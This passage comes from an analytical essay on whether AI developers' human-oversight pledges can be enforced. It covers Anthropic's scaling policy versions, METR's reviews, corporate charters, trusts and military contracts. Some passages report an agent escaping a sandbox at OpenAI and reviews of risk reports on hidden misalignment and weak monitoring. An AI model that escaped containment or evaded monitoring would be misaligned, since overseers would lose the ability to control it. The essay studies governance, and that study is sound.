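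The critics are right that the promise could not hold Anthropic to a pause it no longer wanted. But it did influence the company in less demanding ways. Anthropic says it developed better classifiers to comply with ASL-3, and that the burden on its operations was reasonable. The policy seems to have worked as an internal deadline for safeguards that the company could adopt without too much disruption. That is useful, but much less than many readers of the 2023 policy would have expected.

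### What Anthropic added

Version 3.0 drops the promise to pause and relies mainly on public disclosure instead. Anthropic must maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company describes these goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promises to grade its own progress openly. It may change the goals, but says it will try not to make one less ambitious merely because it cannot reach it.

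One of Anthropic's goals was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system at least as good at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties it ran from April to September. The goal was specific enough that a failure would have been visible, which was not true of most of the accords in the previous section, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had succeeded.

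The risk reports matter more for oversight because they extend to models that Anthropic uses only internally. They cover such a model if Anthropic decides that it poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models, and they always cover models deployed for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must explain whether the benefits justify the risks and report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described before. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make its own comparatively harmless, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer need to approve it.

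The policy requires a full outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to assess the risk. A model counts as "highly capable" once it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. People within Anthropic's governance judge whether each condition is met. In February the company said its current models did not yet require such a review.

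Anthropic has since made the policy stronger in some places and weaker in others:

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | New definition of the threshold for automated AI research; a statement that Anthropic may consider a pause even if no commitment requires one |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The trust can demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewers |
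| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons now depends on whether a model can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | A higher threshold for automated AI research; at least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff, see the completely unredacted reports; Anthropic must disclose each redaction |

Version 3.2 is the clearest improvement because the trust can now insist on a review that management does not want. The trust has no similar power over amendments, so the board could approve a later version that removes this right.

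The threshold for automated AI research shows how much can depend on a definition. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this with two alternatives. Either the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI had plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Version 3.4 then made the second alternative harder to satisfy. Let p be the current or expected rate of progress, c the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and h the fastest sustained rate that it has observed without such help. The required doubling changed as follows:

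**version 3.1: p ≥ 2c**

**version 3.4: p ≥ 2 × max(c, h)**

Suppose progress once ran at 10 units a year without AI. Chips have since become scarce, so progress without AI would now be 6 units a year, but AI raises it to 12. Under version 3.1, this part of the threshold is met because progress has doubled from 6 to 12. Under version 3.4, the rate would have to reach 20.

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of a dramatic acceleration in which AI systems improve their successors. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the trend may continue. This is a sensible way to define an acceleration, but AI would still be responsible for half the progress in this example, and people could have lost much of their understanding of the research without any acceleration. The definition also determines when an outside review becomes compulsory and when Anthropic's remaining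 commitments to delay apply.

### When a rival takes more risk

Version 3.0 also introduced commitments that depend on competitors, and version 3.4 retains them. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation ends once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary. A third commitment requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to copy a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is comparable, but does not require it to delay.

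None of these commitments requires a delay if a careless rival is close behind, which is the most likely situation in a race and the one in which the 2023 promise would have been hardest to keep. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets requirements but allows exceptions. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

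The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser than OpenAI's framework. Google describes some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they help society much less if only one company applies them. It says its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on whether" other organisations adopt similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not pair this caveat with duties to confirm the change in risk, announce the adjustment and stay safer than the rival.

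A clause like OpenAI's or Google's lets a company stop meeting a requirement without amending or breaching its framework. Because the exception is already written into the framework, the burden of obtaining consent, d, may be smaller than for an ordinary amendment. OpenAI must announce an adjustment, so it would still face the harm to its reputation, r2, whereas Google could invoke its clause more quietly.

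There is a good argument for conditional promises. A company that promises to wait if its rivals do gives them a reason to wait, whereas an unconditional promise lets them take advantage of the company's restraint. A conditional promise is also more honest if the company would have abandoned the unconditional one anyway. But rivals can respond to the promise only if they can tell when the condition holds, and in these frameworks each company decides that for itself, often using information that nobody else has.

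### METR checks Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and its reviews are the best available evidence of what outside checking can accomplish. In May 2026, it examined Anthropic's claim in one report that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged later, including its own tests of the model, Claude Opus 4.6.

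In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the argument that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the company's August report, so they saw more than the public did but had no broader access to check the report against the company's records. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's check of the text.

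Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk in July was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

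For a promise of human control, METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the fact that it agreed. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do serious damage, the argument weakens with each more capable model. Anthropic anticipates this in its policy, and expects developers to rely more on monitoring, restrictions and evidence about a model's behaviour as the risk becomes harder to rule out. The reviewers found those parts less convincing.

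The October terms were weaker than those in Anthropic's policy for a formal outside review, under which reviewers may publish any criticism that does not reveal confidential information. The October terms were also about to change. On 15 October, five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to an employee's, to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems.

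With more access, METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The policy gives outsiders no power to impose such a judgment, even when they are well informed.

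The public could not check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and say whether they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is independent.

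*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or a family member, partner or housemate there, but not those with friends there. METR's published criticisms are some evidence against the suspicion that it goes easy on Anthropic. Gyges's other objection, that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke, is harder to answer. METR can make a breach more embarrassing, which raises r1, but it cannot fine the company or stop a model.

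### Pauses that companies chose

OpenAI's pause in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, shows that a developer may stop even when no one forces it to. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of any model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement until it has specified adequate safeguards.

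That rule depends on a model's capabilities, so an accident alone does not trigger it. The same version lists the undermining of safeguards as a subject for research but sets no level at which OpenAI must stop. The rule could apply if an escape revealed that a model had Critical abilities. But OpenAI presented the pause as its own decision, and California's law requires developers to report serious safety incidents, not to stop training after them. Most likely, no rule required the pause, and OpenAI was also free to decide when to end it.

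Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that in November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause doesn't by itself prevent the company from training those models or using them internally. In version 3.4 of its safety framework, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that its commitments do not cover.

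In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic's recent measures as voluntary, unilateral steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development as a whole was neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Both companies' pauses are evidence that their managers will sometimes accept a loss for safety, but they do not assure outsiders that current or future managers will do so again.

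### How quickly the sample pledge could disappear

Anthropic's policy already makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving relevant decisions on development and deployment. Adding the sample pledge to version 3.4 would bring a separate, named human committee into that process, but the committee would keep its powers only as long as the pledge stayed in the policy.

Deleting the sentence would require the chief executive and the officer to propose the change and the board to approve it. If the board had seven members and decided by simple majority, five people could make the change: the officer, Amodei (the chief executive and a director) and three other directors. The trust's members could not block it, even if they all objected. Customers, regulators and the public would have no vote under the policy.

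The public would learn of the change by the day it took effect, but might have no warning. The board could vote in the morning, Anthropic could post the new version at noon, and the unapproved model could start work that afternoon. The company would risk losing some trust, but the burden of repeal, d, would be little more than having to persuade the directors.

A breach could remain hidden for much longer. Anthropic's risk reports describe its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic started using an unapproved model just after that date, the report could leave it out, and the next report might not appear for six months. The public could wait about seven months to learn of the breach, and might never learn of it if Anthropic judged that the model posed no significantly greater risk than earlier ones. If Anthropic judged the risk to be significantly greater, it would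 have to publish an analysis within 30 days of that decision.

Employees would be the most likely to notice a breach early. They can report it anonymously, and Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep them from raising safety concerns publicly. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board but doesn't have to tell the public.

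## Charters, benefit-corporation status and trusts that choose directors

A developer can make its promises harder to delete by writing them into its founding documents or by letting people outside management choose the directors. Anthropic and OpenAI have each done some of this. But these arrangements mostly protect a broad mission and the right to pick the people in charge, so a company can drop a particular safeguard without changing either.

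### Two kinds of charter

In company law, a charter is the certificate of incorporation that founders file with a state to create the company. It sets out the company's purpose, its classes of shares and the voting rights of each class. Directors and shareholders must normally approve an amendment, and a shareholder can ask a court to block an act that violates the certificate. Some AI developers also call a statement of principles on their website a charter, but that statement does not have the certificate's legal force.

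In its Charter of April 2018, a statement of principles on its website, OpenAI wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is the legal duty of a trustee or director to act for someone else's benefit. OpenAI's directors owed a duty to the organisation's charitable mission, but that duty came from its certificate of incorporation and charity law, and the Charter added nothing to it.

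In its charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI would also judge whether a rival shared its values, and a rival that thought it qualified could not sue OpenAI for help.

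Anthropic's certificate commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). A later Anthropic announcement described its mission as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI". The announcement puts more weight on safety, but the directors' legal duty is tied to the wording in the certificate.

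### Delaware's public benefit corporation

Anthropic and OpenAI's main company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires such a company to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. It defines a public benefit broadly, as any positive effect on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. The benefit may be artistic, religious or scientific. The founders choose it and how precisely to word it.

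The directors must then balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The statute doesn't rank these or give any of them a minimum weight.

Suppose the directors of a benefit corporation let a model start work without the committee's approval to save a month of research. They have read and discussed the safety staff's objections and decided that the benefits are worth the risk. They have probably done their duty, because a balancing decision only has to be "informed and disinterested" and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Unless there is such a conflict or the certificate provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules that let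 companies shield directors from damages, so a director who neglects the mission faces little personal financial risk.

Benefit-corporation status helps a board that wants to keep a human-oversight pledge, but does little to make an unwilling board keep it. In an ordinary company, shareholders might sue directors who gave up profits for safety. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, the status protects Anthropic's board from angry investors when it makes such a choice.

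Members of the public cannot enforce the balancing requirement. Under the statute, directors owe no duty to people simply because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. Shareholders can sue only if they own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. According to H2O, an online library of legal casebooks, Delaware sets no such minimum for shareholders who sue on behalf of an ordinary company.

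Going public greatly lowers this barrier for a very large company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, put Anthropic's expected value at $1.5 trillion. At that price, a 2% stake would be worth $30 billion, which very few investors could afford. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, as Stokel-Walker reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), so a $2 million stake is now enough. Many pension funds and some of the company's employees could bring a case, but they would still have to show that no sensible person could have approved the decision.

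Shareholders would also need evidence, and the statute provides only a little. A benefit corporation must report to them at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose. The board sets the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. The company need not publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

Delaware used to make it harder for a company to give up benefit-corporation status. When the Delaware General Assembly created benefit corporations in 2013, it set special rules for amendments that changed a company's status, including a two-thirds vote to leave. It dropped those rules in 2020, and the general rule for amending a certificate of incorporation now applies. Unless the certificate requires more, the board proposes the change and the holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. In a company with one controlling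 shareholder, giving up the status therefore takes roughly as much effort as calling a meeting.

### How xAI gave up the status

Elon Musk set up his AI company xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation in March 2023. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that the company had ended that status by 9 May 2024. Nevada's rules differ from Delaware's, but both states require shareholders to approve such a change, and Musk controlled xAI.

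xAI did not announce the change. According to CNBC, Musk's own lawyers were still calling it a benefit corporation in a court filing a year later. That filing was part of his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its founding mission.

A company that repeals a pledge loses trust (r2) only if people notice. xAI's certificate was a public record, but hardly anyone seems to have noticed the change for more than a year. Journalists and researchers watch AI companies' safety pages closely but rarely order filings from a state office in Carson City. A promise in a certificate can therefore be easier to drop unnoticed than one on a website. Requiring companies to announce any change to their public purpose before the vote would fix this at little expense.

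### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and later added a profit-making arm under the charity's control. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the shares and still controls the company.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, reviewed its restructuring plan because charitable assets must stay devoted to their purpose. A charity for the benefit of humanity has no particular beneficiary who could go to court, so the state's attorney general acts for the public. Both attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions. California's conditions are in a memorandum that OpenAI signed, and Delaware's are in a statement of no objection.

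As Stokel-Walker reports, the California memorandum confirms that the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. It also explicitly empowers the foundation's Safety and Security Committee to require changes to safety procedures, and even to halt the release of a model that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Under the Delaware conditions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. That goes well beyond the balancing duty in the benefit-corporation statute.

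| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter of 2018 | Nobody | OpenAI edits the page |
| Directors' duty to balance profit and mission | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The board and shareholders amend the certificate |
| Foundation's power over the board | The foundation, and the attorneys general | An amended certificate and new terms with the attorneys general |
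| Safety decisions on the mission alone | The attorneys general, and the foundation by replacing directors | New terms with the attorneys general |
| Committee's power to halt a release | The committee, and the attorneys general if OpenAI ignores it | New terms with the attorneys general |

These undertakings come closer to an enforceable pledge than anything in a safety framework. An attorney general can bring a case about a charity without owning shares or having suffered a personal loss. The signed memorandum probably gives California the strongest legal position, since OpenAI cannot easily dispute what it agreed to. OpenAI must also tell the Delaware attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance, so it could not make such a change quietly, as xAI did.

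Each official can also agree to relax the terms, which weakens the arrangement. OpenAI would have to persuade both offices, but neither needs approval from the legislature or the public. Attorneys general stand for election and have many other cases. A successor might think the conditions are outdated or not want to spend years in court against a company that employs thousands of Californians.

People inside the structure may also be reluctant to use it. Ellen Aprill, a tax scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and with so much money at stake "it's hard not to be dazzled", she said. She added that the company has to publish so little that outsiders can hardly tell how well it is governed.

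OpenAI has partly addressed this concern. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Delaware's conditions required a second such director within a year. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Both directors can raise concerns without owing anything to the company's shareholders, but they are too few to outvote the other directors.

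OpenAI's history gives a reason to doubt that a board's legal powers are enough in practice. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board exercised its legal right to fire Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. The crisis also put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Four days after the firing, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

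An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, led to the dismissal, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous model. Staff might support the board if the danger were obvious. But the episode does show that the right to remove a chief executive gives a board little power if the company cannot run without the employees who would leave with him.

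### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI and donated tens of millions of dollars to it. In 2024 he sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of turning a charity for the benefit of humanity into a business and of deceiving him about it. His main claims at trial, according to Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire* (2026), were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. That is, he accused OpenAI of misusing assets given for a charitable purpose and of keeping a gain that in fairness belonged elsewhere.

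In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to freeze OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's lawsuit went on. She thought it too close to call whether Musk's dealings with the founders had created a charitable trust. That question went to trial in the spring of 2026 but was never resolved.

The jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI heard three weeks of testimony and took about two hours to reject his claims. It found Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, as Goldman reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The nine jurors were unanimous, but their verdict was only advisory. According to Michigan Public (2026), the judge agreed and dismissed the case.

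The result doesn't vindicate OpenAI's restructuring, although it is sometimes taken that way, and it doesn't support Musk's account either. A donor who had stronger written evidence and sued sooner might still win a similar case.

The deadline for suing is an obstacle to enforcing a mission, though. OpenAI changed over most of a decade, through a for-profit arm, several investments from Microsoft and finally a new corporate form. Anyone who had sued after an early step would have been told that the charity was still in control. By the time the change was unmistakable, a court could find that the plaintiff should have sued years before. A breach of the sample pledge would occur on a specific date, the day the unapproved model starts work, so the parties would at least know when the time limit began to run.

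### How Anthropic's trust works

No charity controls Anthropic, so no attorney general supervises it in the way that two supervise OpenAI. Anthropic relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it designed. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who are meant to be insulated from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which pays nothing but lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. That power grew in steps as time passed and Anthropic raised money.

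The trust now chooses four of the seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing, says that these directors "will constitute a majority" of the authorised board. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic's founders helped choose the original five trustees.

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in office that month, when the fifth seat was empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist.

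One of the trust's four board seats was also empty, which matters more because the trustees had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the chief executive broke ties under the certificate in force earlier in October. Dario Amodei would therefore have decided a three-to-three split between the trust's directors and the others. The trustees could gain the majority they were entitled to by filling the seat.

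### Who can overrule the trustees

Under the prospectus, a company owned by the seven co-founders also receives a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. The company elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic had asked its shareholders to approve such control before the listing. Members of the public can buy Class A shares, but the prospectus warns that they will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any vote.

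The Class F share pays no dividends, and new stock cannot dilute it. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the share, its vote follows the split among the Class A votes. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees should gain influence as the founders leave. At that point the board will also divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows any attempt to take it over.

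凤凰网 reports that one of the trust's four directors on the seven-member board is a "designated" director. If the trustees nominate someone for that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to a vote of the employees. The trustees can therefore count on choosing only three directors by themselves, and their majority may depend on the employees.

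Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the nominating committee. A listed company would normally keep managers off this committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's control of the board makes it a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. The trust's power therefore lets a senior manager sit on the committee that can challenge the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he probably has this mechanism in mind.

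An employee vote has some merit, because staff see every day how the company treats safety, and many joined because of the mission. But they also own shares, and after OpenAI's experience in 2023, it is hard to be confident that employees with a lot of money at stake would back the trustees against a popular chief executive.

Shareholders may also be able to change the trust itself. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it described "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic gave no figures. In October 2026, loops found no such provisions in the certificate and inferred that they must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

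The founders' new Class F share changes who could use such a provision. If the share counted in full and the provision required two thirds of all votes, the founders would start with 50.1% and need about a third of the remaining votes. If it required 85%, they would need about 70% of the remaining votes. Everyone else together would have 49.9% and could not reach either threshold without the founders. Before the listing, critics worried that large investors such as Amazon and Google might combine against the trust. Those two now hold mainly non-voting stock, and the founders, whom the trust is supposed to check, are best placed to weaken it.

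The founders' voting power is less alarming if they are the people who care most about the mission. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and the Class F share lets them keep their votes after doing so, which makes their power less dependent on the share price. The arrangement still depends on seven people continuing to think as they do now.

### Are the trustees the right people?

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's structure was "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments" he had seen. He also called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, which he thought could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trust's independence.

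Mowshowitz worries instead that the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The four trustees' backgrounds support his view. They have expertise in public health, foreign policy, central banking and physics, but none of them made a career in AI safety. Christiano, who did, was a trustee in 2023.

Announcing Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the trust provides "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" and that its members hold no equity and are independent of managers and investors. It also said the trust picks members for expertise across a wide range of areas. That breadth makes sense, because a trustee's hardest task may be to stand up to a determined chief executive, and running a central bank through a financial crisis is fair preparation for that. Trustees can also hire technical advisers, but they have to know when to ask for advice,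 and a physicist or an economist may not notice that a test of a model was badly designed.

Independence from investors is the strongest part of Anthropic's case, and the listing will test it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the share sale to put growing pressure on the structure. Trustees who hold no shares lose nothing when the price falls, but the employees who might vote on the designated seat do hold shares, and the directors the trustees elect may well hold them too.

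Accounts disagree about how much the trust can do directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal report, calls the trust opaque and says it can stop company decisions. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the release of a dangerous model to go to the board, let alone to the trust. These accounts can both be true if the trust stops decisions by replacing the directors who allow them. Anthropic's safety policy also gives the trustees a few direct rights, such as the right to demand an outside review of a risk report, but the board can amend that policy.

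### The sample pledge under a trust or a foundation

Suppose Anthropic had adopted the sample pledge in its safety policy and its managers then used a model the committee had not approved. The trustees would first have to find out. They could then advise the board to stop the model and, if it refused, replace some of the directors. If those included the designated director, the nominating committee could send the question to the employees. A new board majority could then order the chief executive to switch the model off, or dismiss him. This could take weeks, but the pledge had to be met by the day before the model's first use.

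OpenAI's foundation could act faster because it can replace every director of the company without an employee vote. Its safety committee can also intervene without replacing anyone. But the committee's express power is over the release of models, not the internal use that the sample pledge covers. The committee would have to rely on its power to require changes in safety procedures, and OpenAI could dispute whether that power covers an internal research model.

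The two companies' rules also differ from the sample pledge in what happens when overseers do not act. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the safety committee can step in. If the committee is busy, uninformed or divided, the release goes ahead, whereas the sample pledge would hold it back. This difference may matter more than the members' seniority when a part-time committee oversees a company that moves quickly.

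A developer could write the sample pledge into its certificate of incorporation. Delaware law allows a certificate to transfer decisions from the board to someone else, so the committee's approval could become a legal condition for using a model. If a shareholder sued over a violation, the court would only have to establish whether the committee had approved the model. It would not have to review how the directors balanced profit and mission, so the shareholder should not need the $2 million stake.

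Repeal would then require a board proposal and a shareholder vote, so the chief executive of Anthropic or OpenAI could not do it alone. Under the default rule, Anthropic's founders would have enough votes to approve a repeal by themselves, but the directors chosen by the trust could block the proposal if all four of their seats were filled and all four voted against it. At OpenAI, the foundation could replace any director who proposed repeal, and the company would probably have to notify the Delaware attorney general first.

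Companies have reasons to avoid putting such a clause in the certificate. "Model" and "put to work" would need definitions that lasted for years, and Anthropic has redefined one threshold twice in five months. A badly drafted clause could halt harmless research or invite a lawsuit from a speculator. A narrower clause would avoid much of this trouble. It could establish the committee, allow only the trust or the foundation to remove its members, and require the committee's approval before any model in a listed category is put to work. The list could be kept in a separate document that the board can amend with the committee's consent.

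## Contracts that limit how AI may be used

When a developer makes a promise in a contract, a party outside the company has bargained for that promise and can sue if the developer breaks it, without holding shares or public office. Charter clauses mostly lack such a party. Both sides of a contract have agreed on its wording, and the law supplies remedies even if the contract specifies none.

The usual remedy for breaking such a contract is damages or, if money would be a poor substitute, a court order to keep the promise. The parties can also agree on the amount of damages in advance, though American courts refuse to enforce an amount far above any likely loss. The quickest remedy is often to end the contract and stop paying.

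These rights belong almost entirely to the parties. An outsider can sue only as an intended beneficiary, someone to whom the parties meant to give a right, and courts rarely find that intention in government contracts. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), drug makers had agreed with the federal government to cap the prices they charged certain hospitals and clinics. A county that ran some of these facilities sued, alleging that it had been overcharged. The Supreme Court held that the county could not enforce the agreements, partly because Congress had left enforcement to the government. A citizen who wanted to enforce a limit on military AI would probably have a weaker case, because such a limit protects the public at large.

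The parties can amend a contract whenever both want to, and either can waive the other's breach, sometimes just by carrying on without complaint. In the formula for the cost of abandonment, the burden of repeal, d, is what it takes to get the other party's consent. It may be high in the middle of a contract, but it falls to zero when the contract expires.

### Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon's demand

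American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Contractors that supplied Claude to the Department had to accept Anthropic's usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with the model. Anthropic had relaxed this policy for military work to allow offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

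The weapons limit is a human-oversight pledge, because it keeps people involved in decisions to kill. The surveillance limit protects citizens from their own government, but Anthropic defended both limits together. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the Department used the model.

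In the autumn of 2025, the Department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

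The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The dispute was therefore largely about who decides how the military may use AI. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the government's case well, arguing that decisions about war should rest with officials accountable to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. That is a good reason for the military to switch suppliers, but a weaker reason to punish the supplier it leaves.

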